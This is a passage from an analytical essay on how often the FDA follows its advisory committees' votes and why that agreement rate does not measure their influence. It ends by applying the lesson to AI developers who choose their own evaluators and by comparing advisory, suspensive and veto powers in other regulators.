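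In this study, the FDA appears more lenient than its advisory committees. It departed from 25 of their 207 votes on new drugs, and in 20 of those cases it approved a drug that the committee had voted against.

### Which side is stricter

The two studies overlap by six years, so it would be odd if one described a cautious agency and the other a permissive one. Most of the conflict comes from timing. Zhang and her co-authors stopped the clock after one year, while Daval and his co-authors took their headline figure in November 2022, up to 12 years after the vote. But they also recorded where each new drug stood one year after its vote:

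| | FDA had approved the drug | FDA had not approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee voted for approval | 127 | 22 | 149 |
| Committee voted against | 8 | 58 | 66 |
| Total | 135 | 80 | 215 |

The FDA was stricter than its advisers in 22 of the 30 mismatches in this table (73%), close to the 75% that Zhang and colleagues found.

After the first year, a drug's status could change only from unapproved to approved. Further approvals reduced the number of unapproved drugs with positive votes from 22 to 5, once the researchers had excluded votes that later ones replaced. Approvals after a negative vote rose from 8 to 20, so at least 12 of the 20 came more than a year after the committee met. The agreement rate rose only from 86% to 88% because late approvals removed some mismatches and created others.

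The earlier study, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019), shows the same drift. It counts 62 decisions in which the FDA was stricter than its advisers and 21 in which it was more lenient. Of the 62 stricter decisions, 48 concerned new products, and 29 of those products later won approval. A later count would have found only 19 stricter decisions on new products, and probably some additional approvals after negative votes.

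The 75% figure also partly reflects how often committees vote yes. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable recommendations and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones. Because there were about 270 favourable recommendations and only about 110 unfavourable, these similar rates produced many more strict disagreements than lenient ones.

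That comparison overcorrects slightly, because 12 of the 21 lenient decisions concerned safety measures. Excluding safety votes, the FDA withheld approval after a little under a quarter of favourable votes and granted it after roughly a tenth of unfavourable ones. The agency was therefore more cautious about approvals than its committees during that period, at least within the first year. The gap is much smaller in the later data, where after a year the FDA had withheld approval from 15% of the new drugs with positive votes and approved 12% of those with negative votes.

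Two unusual years may largely explain the difference between the periods. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, almost half of the 62 strict decisions came in 2008 and 2009, and less than 10% in 2014 and 2015. Daval and his co-authors' data start in 2010, which probably also helps explain why their one-year agreement rate is 86% and not 78%.

In 12 of the 13 disagreements over safety, the FDA had not taken a measure that the committee wanted, such as adding a warning to a label. Together with the 61 approvals it had not granted, this means that in 73 of the 83 disagreements the FDA had not yet done something its advisers recommended. "Stricter" may therefore not be the best word for the agency, which is slower to act than its committees recommend, whether the action would help or hurt the manufacturer.

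The FDA has good reason to be slower than its advisory committees. BioWorld points out that a committee has to vote on the day with whatever data it has, whereas the FDA can ask the company for more information or another study and wait for the answer. Zhang suggested the agency may also avoid new actions to protect its credibility.

### What happens after a negative vote

A positive vote usually led to a quick approval. Among the new drugs that won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Daval and colleagues also report a hazard ratio of 9.42, meaning that among drugs still waiting at any given time, those with a positive vote were winning approval at about nine times the rate of those with a negative vote. The exact ratio is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 15, but even the lower end means a much higher rate of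 approval after a positive vote.

By November 2022 the FDA had approved 97% of the drugs with positive votes and 33% of those with negative votes, so drugs with positive votes were about three times as likely to be approved. The hazard ratio of nine doesn't mean they were nine times as likely, because it also reflects the speed of approval, and many of the drugs with negative votes took a long time to win approval.

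The 700-day median is also easy to misread because it covers only drugs that won approval. Most drugs with a negative vote were still unapproved when the study ended. Of those that were approved, a quarter took less than 295 days and another quarter took more than 1,567 days (over four years).

Even so, the FDA eventually approved the drug after 26 of the 66 negative votes, or 39%. These were the 20 drugs already mentioned and six others whose committees first voted against them and later voted in favour.

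Whether a later approval overrules a committee's negative vote depends on what changed in the meantime. Committees sometimes vote to wait for a particular trial. One advised the FDA to wait for more results before deciding whether to approve the cancer drug pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer. The FDA did so, then approved the new use. An approval like that follows a negative vote but does not seem to go against the committee's advice.

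The FDA approved selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, in July 2019, even though its committee had voted 8–5 to delay a decision until a larger trial had finished. This looks much more like overruling, but according to MedCity News the agency had also seen confidential early data from the larger trial. One committee member objected that the FDA should have waited until those data were public.

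Asking the advisers again is the clearest way to find out whether new evidence has answered their objection. The FDA held a second vote on eight drugs. Six had lost the first vote, and all six won the second. The FDA then approved all eight. But it chose which drugs to bring back, probably those with better new data, so the advisers might not have changed their minds about the rest. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) reports that the agency did not convene another committee for the 20 drugs it approved with only a negative vote.

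Few of the new drugs that the FDA approves have received a negative committee vote. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) describes an earlier study by Daval and other colleagues of 482 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. Committees had reviewed 114 of them and voted against 10, or 9% of those reviewed. The 2023 study's count was higher, at 20, probably because it also included new versions of older medicines, such as the opioid hydrocodone.

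### How much agreement is due to chance

Chance alone would produce some of the 86% agreement, because committees usually vote yes and the FDA usually approves. A committee that voted yes on every drug would have matched the FDA's one-year decision in 135 of the 215 cases, or 63%.

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the FDA's 215 decisions were shuffled at random among the drugs.

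The committees voted yes on 149 of the 215 drugs (69.3%), and the FDA approved 135 (62.8%). If the two decisions were unrelated, both would be favourable for 0.693 × 0.628, or 43.5%, of the drugs. The committees voted no on 30.7% and the FDA withheld approval from 37.2%, so both would be unfavourable for 0.307 × 0.372, or 11.4%. The committees and the FDA would therefore agree on about 55% of the drugs by chance.

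Kappa is then the agreement above chance, divided by the most that it could have been:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.860 − 0.549) / (1 − 0.549) = 0.69

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa for the FDA and its committees was about 0.69, which is strong agreement, but weaker than a reader might infer from the 86% figure.

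The same calculation for November 2022 gives a kappa of 0.68, so agreement beyond chance was no higher than it had been after one year. The raw agreement rate had risen by two percentage points, but by then the FDA had approved 78% of the drugs, which made matches by chance more likely.

The FDA agreed with its advisers nearly as often in an older set of votes. *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, by Ma, Singh and colleagues, covers 63 meetings between 2001 and 2010 at which members voted directly on whether to approve a new drug. The FDA's decision matched 55 of the votes (87%), with a kappa of 0.67.

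Kappa counts an approval after a negative vote and a refusal after a positive one as equally serious, although patients and manufacturers would not. It also measures whether the committee agreed with the FDA, not whether the committee was right about the drug. Ma and colleagues calculate that committees had endorsed 96% of the drugs that the FDA approved, which is the "sensitivity" of committee votes as a test for FDA approval. This figure doesn't give the likelihood ratio from the earlier example, which depends on how often an adviser warns about products that really are too dangerous.

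The underlying counts are also coarse. Many committees voted on a drug without specifying which patients should get it, so Daval and his co-authors could not check whether the FDA approved it for the patients the advisers had in mind. If the committee supported broad use and the FDA approved a narrow one, they counted this as agreement. When a committee voted several times at one meeting, they counted its recommendation as positive if any of those votes favoured any use.

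### When disagreement is more likely

A divided committee is the best-supported predictor that the FDA will disagree with its advisers. Zhang and colleagues used a regression to hold other features of the meetings constant, and found that the FDA was less likely to depart from a recommendation when a larger share of members voted with the majority. The result was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

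This is roughly what one would expect if officials treated a narrow vote as weak evidence. An official who departs from an 8–5 recommendation still agrees with five of the 13 experts. But a drug that divides a committee is probably also a hard case for the FDA's own staff, so the agency would disagree more often after narrow votes even if officials ignored the votes.

The FDA has followed some narrow committee votes and gone against others. In 2018 a committee supported the drug volanesorsen by 12 votes to 8, but the FDA had not approved it by November 2022. The agency has also gone against a lopsided vote, approving the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 although no committee member had voted for it.

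In 87% of the meetings that Ma and his co-authors studied, at least two thirds of the members voted the same way. Drugs with stronger support tended to be approved faster. The median wait was 140 days when at least two thirds of the members had voted yes and 191 days when the share was between one third and two thirds. It was 699 days when the share was a third or less, but that last figure is based on at most two drugs.

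A vote count might conceal members' doubts. Zhang acknowledged to Brennan that her study would miss any hesitation that members expressed. In *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (2025), Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues read the explanations that members of the FDA's cancer drug committee gave for 990 votes between 2008 and 2022. Only 9.3% showed any struggle over whether to vote yes or no.

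How often members had difficulty depended on the wording of the FDA's question. Greenberg and colleagues estimate that members had difficulty about 4% of the time when asked whether the FDA should approve a drug, 9% when asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and 19% when asked whether to keep or withdraw an approved use. So the split between members seems to capture most of a committee's uncertainty about cancer drugs, but less of it when the question is about withdrawing an approved use. Members can also be unsure without saying so.

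The 2019 study's other predictor of disagreement was safety measures, but the later study weakens the evidence for it. The FDA departed from 13 of 27 safety recommendations (48%) in the 2019 study, but from only 3 of 26 in the later one. Timing probably explains part of the gap again, since a label change that takes 18 months counts as a disagreement after one year but as agreement in a later check. The studies also covered different years, the first included devices, and both samples were small. In both studies, most disagreements arose because the FDA failed to take the recommended measure, which happened in 12 of the 13 cases in the first and all three in the second.

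Several factors that critics of the FDA might expect to matter did not predict whether the agency disagreed with its advisers. These included public comments at the meeting, newspaper coverage in the six months before it, and whether the drug was for a rare disease or in a special programme for urgent needs. Advisers' conflicts of interest did not predict disagreement either, though they raise separate problems.

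Public pressure may still have influenced the FDA in particular cases. The study had only 83 disagreements to analyse, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and its authors thought it might not have captured recent growth in the number and sponsorship of public speakers. The best-known case came just after the study's data ended. In 2016 a committee voted 8–5 against accelerated approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, though one member said afterwards that he had meant to vote yes. The FDA approved the drug that September after a public outcry and a dispute among its staff.

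### Other counts and the most recent votes

Later counts are close to Daval's. 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for committee meetings, found 86% agreement across 133 meetings on drugs, biological products and devices from 2017 to 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*. The firm looked only at the FDA's first action after each meeting, so a rejection followed by an approval still counted as a rejection. The FDA was more often stricter than its advisers, as one would expect when later approvals are left out, with 12 rejections after positive votes and six approvals after negative ones.

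*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether it matters who sits on the committee. Half of the voting members at the 88 drug meetings studied were temporary. The FDA's action within 12 months matched 75 of the 88 recommendations, or 85.2%. The researchers counted three ties as disagreements, and the rate is 88% without them.

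The votes give little evidence that the FDA picks temporary members who will agree with it. If only the temporary members had voted, their recommendation would have matched the FDA's action in 77 meetings, compared with 71 for the permanent members, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The groups did differ in how they disagreed with the agency. Nine of the temporary members' 11 mismatches favoured having the product on the market, compared with 10 of the permanent members' 17. That difference was statistically significant, but with so few cases it is best treated as a lead for further research.

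The table compares the main counts.

| Count | Votes | When the researchers checked | Agreement | Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2001–2010 | 63 on new drugs | no fixed limit given | 87% | 6 of 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2008–2015 | 376 on drugs and devices | after 1 year | 78% | 62 of 83 |
| Daval and colleagues, 2010–2021 | 215 on new drugs | after 1 year | 86% | 22 of 30 |
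| Daval and colleagues, 2010–2021 | 207 on new drugs | November 2022 | 88% | 5 of 25 |
| 3D Communications, 2017–2022 | 133 on drugs, biological products and devices | first FDA action | 86% | 12 of 18 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017–2021 | 88 on drugs | within 12 months | 85% | not comparable because of ties |

The periods in these six rows overlap, so several of the studies counted many of the same meetings. This partly explains why their results agree, so the rows are not six independent confirmations.

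Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 studies of what affects FDA approvals apart from trial data. The most consistent finding, reached by several independent research teams, was that the FDA's decisions closely agreed with its advisory committees. Ten of the 15 studies mainly measured how fast the FDA decided, not what it decided. Only one, by Lavertu and Weimer in 2011, tried to estimate how much committee votes influenced the outcome, rather than how often they matched it. It found that a larger share of yes votes made approval more likely and faster.

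Forrest and colleagues also conclude that when the FDA and its committees disagree, the FDA is usually the more cautious of the two. The one-year counts fit that conclusion, as does a 2018 study by McCormack, in which 81% of disagreements were refusals after a positive vote. But as of November 2022, four out of five disagreements on new drugs were approvals that a committee had opposed.

In 2025, the FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Two were approvals after negative votes and one was a rejection after a positive vote. Jefferies put the disagreement rate for 2020 to 2024 at 16%. If that were still the underlying rate, three or more disagreements in seven votes would happen about 9% of the time, so the 2025 figure is only weak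 evidence that the FDA has become less willing to follow its advisers.

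## Why agreement does not show influence

Since the FDA's actions matched 88% of its committees' votes, it is tempting to conclude that the committees' advice carries great weight with the agency. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The FDA's later action matched the vote in 88% of cases.
2. The FDA would often have acted differently if the committee had voted the other way, or had not met.
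3. The votes are a fair sample of the decisions in which outside advice could have mattered.

The first premise is well supported, but the agreement rate is no evidence for the other two. Suppose officials decide on 100 drugs before any committee meets and never change their minds. If the advisers reach the same conclusion on 88 of the drugs, the agreement rate is 88%, but the advice has had no effect. Now suppose officials initially disagree with the committee on all 100 drugs, and the committee persuades them on half. The agreement rate is only 50%, but the advice has changed 50 decisions.

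Daval and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the agreement they found: the advisers may often convince the FDA, they may accurately predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the committee in a way that favours the decision it wants. Only the first is influence. Advisers and officials may also reach the same answer because they read the same evidence, or the FDA may consult a committee mainly when it expects the advice to help. Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA has become more selective about convening committees, but they don't use this to explain the agreement. Forrest and colleagues do, and warn that the agreement may therefore be "partly artifactual".

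### Shared evidence and shared pressure

Much of the agreement probably arises because everyone is reading the same trials. Zuckerman (2025), in *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, draws on her experience of hundreds of advisory committee meetings as head of a health research nonprofit. Members get both briefing documents weeks beforehand, and if a trial is clearly good or clearly bad, most competent readers will notice.

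In July 2025, for example, an FDA advisory committee voted 10–1 that two companies had not shown that the antipsychotic Rexulti worked for post-traumatic stress disorder. The FDA rejected the application in September. The trial results were mixed, so officials could easily have rejected the drug without a meeting. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* treats the rejection as a case of the agency following its advisers, and it may have been one.

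Committee members also learn the staff's views from the FDA's document, so the agency can influence the committee. A member who defers to the staff raises the agreement rate without adding any information. Members seem less likely to be deliberately predicting the FDA's decision, because they gain little by guessing right.

Advisers and officials may also respond to the same pressure. Many companies recruit and train patients to speak at the public hearing. Zuckerman says numerous committee members have told her they voted for products of questionable efficacy because they didn't want to seem indifferent to the patients. Officials hear the same patients, and if both groups give in, a researcher counting votes will record an agreement even though the advisers may not have influenced the officials.

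### Writing the question and picking the panel

Daval and Kesselheim found wide variation in the wording and substance of the FDA's voting questions. The FDA asked the committee reviewing the cancer drug olaparib whether one study supported accelerated approval or whether the decision should wait for another trial. The committee voted 11–2 to wait, and the FDA approved the drug anyway. A question only about whether to approve the drug might have produced a different vote, since it would not have offered waiting as the alternative.

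Leading questions don't always get the answer they suggest. The FDA asked the aducanumab committee whether, "in light of the understanding provided by" exploratory analyses and other results, it was reasonable to treat one of the two main trials as primary evidence that the drug worked. The wording seems to invite a yes, but ten members said no and one was uncertain.

An agency that expects disagreement can also ask a question that no decision could contradict. Daval and Kesselheim call a question "confirmable" if the FDA must later either follow the answer or reject it. "Should the drug be approved?" is confirmable, but a question about how industry or the FDA could improve patients' access to devices is not. About a fifth of the drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 included no vote on a regulatory action. Many of these meetings had ordinary purposes, such as discussing trial design,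 but they could not have produced a recorded disagreement.

Daval and Kesselheim want the FDA to adopt standard wording for voting questions, with at least one yes-or-no question tied to the legal standard for the decision. This would make votes easier to compare. Daval and his other co-authors list the effect of wording on votes as a subject for future research, so nobody knows how much of the agreement wording explains.

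The evidence on panel selection is also thin. Temporary and permanent members have similar agreement rates, but this is only weak reassurance because the FDA appoints both groups, and the comparison would miss any bias they share. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest studying how the agency identifies temporary members. Zuckerman writes that the FDA sometimes seemed to have "stacked the deck", which is one experienced observer's impression.

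### The power not to ask

The strongest reason to distrust the agreement rate is that the FDA usually decides whether a committee meets. If the agency can guess what its advisers will say, it can avoid most disagreements by not convening them.

Suppose officials intend to approve 100 drugs regardless of advice, and a committee would support 60 of them and oppose 40. If the officials consult the committee about every drug, the agreement rate is 60%. If they can predict its view correctly four times out of five, and consult it only when they expect support, they will ask about 48 of the drugs it supports and 8 of those it opposes. The agreement rate is then 48 out of 56, or 86%, although the advice has not influenced any approval. The officials have also avoided 32 objections that would otherwise be on the public record.

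The FDA has been consulting its advisory committees less often. In 2010, committees had reviewed 12 of the 22 new drugs it approved, or 55%. The share peaked at 59% in 2011 and had fallen to 6%, or three drugs, by 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic can't explain most of the decline, because the share had already dropped from 16 of 45 drugs in 2015 to 4 of 46 in 2017. It later recovered in part. Arnold Ventures' *FDA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act* reports that committees reviewed 11 of the 55 novel drugs approved in 2023.

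Agreement stayed fairly steady through the decline, so the agreement rate alone would not have revealed it. Even if the committees had decided the outcome for all three drugs they reviewed in 2021, they would have determined only 6% of that year's new drug approvals.

These figures don't prove that the FDA was avoiding criticism, because meetings take a lot of work and the agency may have come to rely more on its own reviewers. Some cases are harder to explain that way. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the FDA authorised that booster without reconvening the committee. More evidence may have accumulated in the meantime, but the advisers had no chance to say whether it resolved their objections.

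In another example, the FDA granted accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab in January 2023 without consulting a committee, less than two years after the uproar over aducanumab. US law requires the agency to give reasons for skipping this step with a new kind of drug. The agency explained in a single sentence of its approval letter that lecanemab "did not raise new or unexpected safety or efficacy issues" for its class. Many doctors disagreed about the drug's benefits and risks, which is normally a good reason to get outside advice. After public criticism, the FDA convened a committee that June, before deciding whether to grant full approval.

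On the other hand, committees opposed about 30% of the new drugs they voted on, which would be unlikely if the FDA consulted them only when it expected their support. The FDA may have welcomed some of those votes, since a negative vote also helps officials justify a rejection. But it approved other drugs that committees had opposed, and the meetings made those approvals harder to defend.

Robert Califf, who led the FDA under President Biden, made it clear to Zuckerman and other nonprofit leaders that he disliked the criticism that followed approvals that went against a vote. If officials dislike going against votes, then votes probably do influence them, but officials also have a reason to avoid holding another one.

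### Committees and hand-picked panels in 2025 and 2026

The FDA's use of its committees then fell much further. It held 38 committee meetings of all kinds in 2024 but 11 between January and 6 November 2025, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News' *FDA Advisory Committees* (2025). BioSpace reported that seven meetings in 2025 concerned drug applications, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024.

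George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre for part of that year, wanted to stop asking committees to vote on individual drugs. He argued in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* that they would be more useful on general questions, such as which outcomes a trial in Duchenne muscular dystrophy should measure. This is reasonable, because one good answer could guide many companies. But if committees gave only general advice, there would be no votes on particular drugs for the FDA to go against.

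The health department defended the cuts to FDA advisory meetings by citing industry complaints about cost and delay. Yet several companies had publicly asked for meetings, and at least three said the FDA had told them to prepare for one and then changed its mind, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. Some FDA staff thought the agency had held unnecessary meetings in the past, for example to provide political cover.

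In early 2022, Marty Makary called it "a slap in the face to science" when the FDA approved COVID-19 boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine committee. But after becoming FDA commissioner in 2025, he described the agency's committees as "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive" and began to convene what he called expert panels.

Zuckerman describes these panels as two-hour events at which about 8 to 12 people chosen by the FDA each spoke for a few minutes and answered easy questions. The public could watch but not speak, and the FDA published no written review of the evidence. One panel of 12 recommended removing the boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, from hormone treatments for menopause. Health officials announced in November 2025 that they would remove them.

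That counts as 100% agreement, but it is very weak evidence that the panel changed Makary's mind, because he had picked its members and most of what they said seemed to match his opinion. The panel may still have been right about the medicine.

After the Rexulti meeting in July 2025, no FDA committee considered a drug application for nine months. The agency scheduled the next such meetings for 30 April 2026, on two AstraZeneca cancer drugs. Consultants interviewed by BioSpace attributed the gap partly to agency leaders' scepticism about committees, but also to stricter limits on industry ties, staff shortages and turnover. The drug centre had had five heads in 16 months. The agency may therefore have failed to hold some meetings more because it was disorganised than because it wanted to avoid particular answers.

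In June, an FDA committee unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had refused to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). The agency had reversed that refusal before the committee voted, so the vote can't have caused the reversal. On 30 September, the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new committee members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its regulatory process.

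This may not last, because consultation depends heavily on who is in charge. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for a second time in December, and some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

### What would show influence

The most direct test would use a record of the deciding officials' intentions before the vote to count how often they changed course when the committee disagreed. The FDA's briefing documents are only a partial substitute for such a record, because they give the views of staff reviewers, whom senior officials can overrule. The head of the drug centre overruled them when she approved eteplirsen.

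A committee meeting in July 2026 nearly provided such a test. FDA staff had advised against letting specialised pharmacies make medicines from several peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people inject in the hope of better health. The committee voted 8–6, with one abstention, to allow the first two peptides, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. Over two days it backed six of the seven it considered. Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, called it highly unusual for a committee to vote against the staff's advice.

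If the FDA follows the committee's votes on peptides, that would not by itself show that the votes influenced the agency. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had already supported wider access to peptides. The panel also included experts who promote the products, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026). The FDA might therefore have reached the same decision without the vote, regardless of what its staff had written.

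Another method is to compare drugs that narrowly won a vote with drugs that narrowly lost. A drug that wins 7–6 is probably much like one that loses 6–7, so if the FDA approves far more of the narrow winners, the majority itself must matter to officials. But close votes are rare. In only about 13% of the votes that Ma and colleagues examined did neither side get two thirds of the members. At that rate, the 215 votes on new drugs in the later study would include about 28 such votes, and not all of those would be close enough to use. The method would also miss the influence of the discussion, and of a close vote that officials treated as a tie.

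Random referral would solve more of these problems. The FDA could take a group of borderline applications, send half to a committee by lottery, and compare the outcomes of the two halves. A fixed rule could work almost as well. If every drug tested on fewer than 500 patients had to go to a committee, researchers could compare drugs just above and just below that cutoff. Either approach would measure the effect of the whole consultation, including what officials learned from the discussion, and would prevent the FDA from choosing which drugs the committee reviews.

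Researchers also need to look for changes short of a reversal. A committee might persuade the FDA to approve a drug for fewer patients, add a warning or require another study. In September 2026, advisers supported the company Grail's blood test for many cancers, but said it should not replace the screening that medical guidelines recommend (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*). If the FDA approves the test, the advisers' influence might show only in the wording of the label. To detect it, a researcher would need the draft label from before the meeting.

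No published study appears to have used any of these designs to measure the effect of committee votes on the FDA. *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (Lavertu and Weimer, 2011) comes closest. It analysed decisions on drugs and devices from 1997 to 2006 and found that yes votes were associated with approval even after controlling for other features of the product. It also examined the FDA's choice to consult a committee, but could do so only for products the agency eventually approved. The controls could not fully capture what officials already thought of the evidence, so strong evidence might have persuaded both the committee and the agency.

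Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, studied whether the FDA committees' recommendations are right. They used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to build a mathematical model of how members learn during a meeting. The model puts the chance of a correct recommendation above 80% for seven of 15 committees and below 50% for four. It also suggests that cutting deliberation time would make the advice considerably less accurate. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, since nobody has a list of which drugs deserved approval. If they are roughly right, the discussion produces useful information, but the FDA could still ignore it.

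Daval and Kesselheim describe another suggestive result, from the political scientist Susan Moffitt. Among new drugs approved from 1986 to 2009, those that had gone to a committee with few or no conflicts of interest had fewer safety problems after they reached the market. If the FDA mostly refers difficult drugs, we would expect them to have more. But the agency chose which drugs to refer, so the comparison can't establish that the committees caused the difference.

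Califf has said it is "extremely useful" for people inside the FDA to learn what other experts think before deciding. Together with Lavertu and Weimer's results, this makes it likely that committees have some influence, but it is unknown how much of the 88% that influence explains.

### Developers that choose their evaluators

An AI developer usually has more freedom than the FDA to arrange for agreement. The FDA has to hold most committee meetings in public and publish the transcripts, while a developer can often choose privately who does the evaluation, when it happens and which risks are tested. If a developer had already decided to release 100 models, and could predict evaluators' advice as well as the officials in the earlier example, it too could report 86% agreement without having changed any of its plans.

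This needn't involve bad faith. A company may prefer evaluators it has worked with before, ask them about the risks it understands best, and schedule their work for the week before a launch it has already announced. Evaluators are less likely to object when the scope is that narrow, and the company would find it harder to act on an objection so close to launch.

A developer's claim that it has never gone against an evaluator's deployment recommendation would mean very little by itself, because it would be true of any company that had never received one, and most evaluators don't make them. Outsiders could learn more from a dated record of the company's plans before the evaluator reported and the changes it made afterwards, such as retraining the model or adding a safeguard. They would also need a list of the releases that no external evaluator had tested.

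A developer might reply that it consults selectively because expertise is scarce. Few people would want an AI evaluator to spend three weeks on a minor update while a much more capable model went untested. The FDA could make the same argument, since Lavertu and Weimer found that it often turned to committees when a drug was a new kind of molecule, the political stakes were high, or the agency lacked expertise. If committees mostly see hard cases, 88% agreement is more impressive than it would be for routine ones.

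That is a good argument for being selective, but only if the decider does refer the hard cases. Lecanemab looked like a hard case, and the FDA initially did not refer it to its advisers. Daval and Kesselheim recommend that the FDA publish criteria for referral, as the agency that runs Medicare has done for its own advisory committee. That agency's criteria include significant controversy among experts and conflicting results in published studies. An AI developer could publish similar criteria before it knows how its next model will perform. Outsiders could then check whether the releases it didn't send for testing were mostly minor updates, as the scarcity argument implies, or included some of its largest jumps in capability.

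## Advisory, binding and intermediate powers

Referral criteria determine when a developer has to ask for outside advice. What it then has to do with that advice depends on how much power the evaluator has. The options, from weakest to strongest, are optional consultation, compulsory consultation, a duty to respond, suspensive power and a veto. They differ mainly in who has to act when the evaluator objects.

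| Power | What the decider must do | Who has to act after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Optional consultation | Nothing | The evaluator, who has to persuade a decider that need not have asked |
| Compulsory consultation | Ask before deciding | The evaluator, who still has to persuade the decider |
| Duty to respond | Answer the advice with reasons | The decider, who has to defend any rejection in writing |
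| Suspensive power | Wait | The evaluator, who has to win over the decider, or someone able to forbid the release, before time runs out |
| Veto | Obey | The decider, who has to fix the problem or change the evaluator's mind |

Vetoes also differ in what happens when the evaluator does nothing. In the United States, a drug company can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so the company has to make its case and an overworked agency holds up the product. The FDA can also keep an unsafe dietary supplement off the market, but companies can generally sell supplements without approval, so an unsafe one stays on sale unless the agency acts.

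### Duties to respond in other fields

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can recommend changes but can't order them. Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing, stating whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The Secretary must give reasons for any refusal, and the public can read both the recommendation and the reply. The board also sends recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and states, but this law doesn't require them to reply.

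The board has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone, but the figure covers only recommendations the board has closed, some after many years, and it counts alternative fixes that satisfied the board.

Under the Clean Air Act, courts can enforce the duty to respond. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for common air pollutants, and a committee of seven outside scientists and other experts reviews them. If the agency proposes a limit that differs in any important respect from the committee's advice, it has to explain why. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent the limit back to the agency, which hadn't adequately explained how that limit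 protected public health. The agency later lowered it to 12.

In 2013, however, the same court upheld the agency's ozone limit of 0.075 parts per million, although the committee had recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070. It did so partly because the committee had not made clear how much of its advice was science and how much was a policy judgment about acceptable risk, which is the agency's to make. The judges indicated that they would have been much less forgiving of the agency if the committee had concluded on scientific grounds that people were likely to be harmed at 0.070. This gives AI evaluators another reason to report their findings separately from their view of acceptable risk, since a developer then can't reject the findings by pointing to a difference in values.

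The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is probably the closest match to an AI evaluator, because the nuclear weapons plants it reviews belong to the US Department of Energy, which also largely regulates their safety. When the board makes a recommendation, the Secretary of Energy normally has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. If the secretary rejects it, the board can reaffirm it, and the secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the President decides instead. Energy secretaries have accepted most recommendations at least in part, though some of the promised work has taken years.

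The board reviews the design and construction of new plants, but Congress deliberately specified in law that neither the board's action nor its failure to act may delay or prevent construction.

In the European Union, a committee of the European Medicines Agency gives an opinion on a new drug, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. The Commission must attach a detailed explanation if its draft decision departs from the opinion. In a 2002 case on antibiotics in animal feed, which involved a different scientific committee, an EU court went further and held that an institution rejecting expert advice needs reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the advice. The Commission has few scientists who could write such reasons without outside help, and it almost always follows the agency.

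When the Commission has doubts about a recommendation, it can ask the committee to reconsider. In 2024 it sent back the committee's advice against renewing the authorisation of Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The committee repeated its advice, and in 2025 the Commission declined to renew. The second review kept the drug on the market in the meantime.

American merger law is an example of suspensive power. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and normally wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the wait usually continues until 30 days after the companies have supplied it. The government can use this time to build a case, but it has to persuade a judge to stop the merger permanently.

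### Does legal force increase compliance?

Among these institutions, the legal force of advice is at most loosely related to how often deciders follow it. The European Commission must meet a demanding standard to reject advice and rarely does so. The transport board has less power over the recipients of its recommendations and reports that they follow a little over 80% of them. FDA committees' votes don't bind the agency, but their agreement rates are similar, at 78% to 88%.

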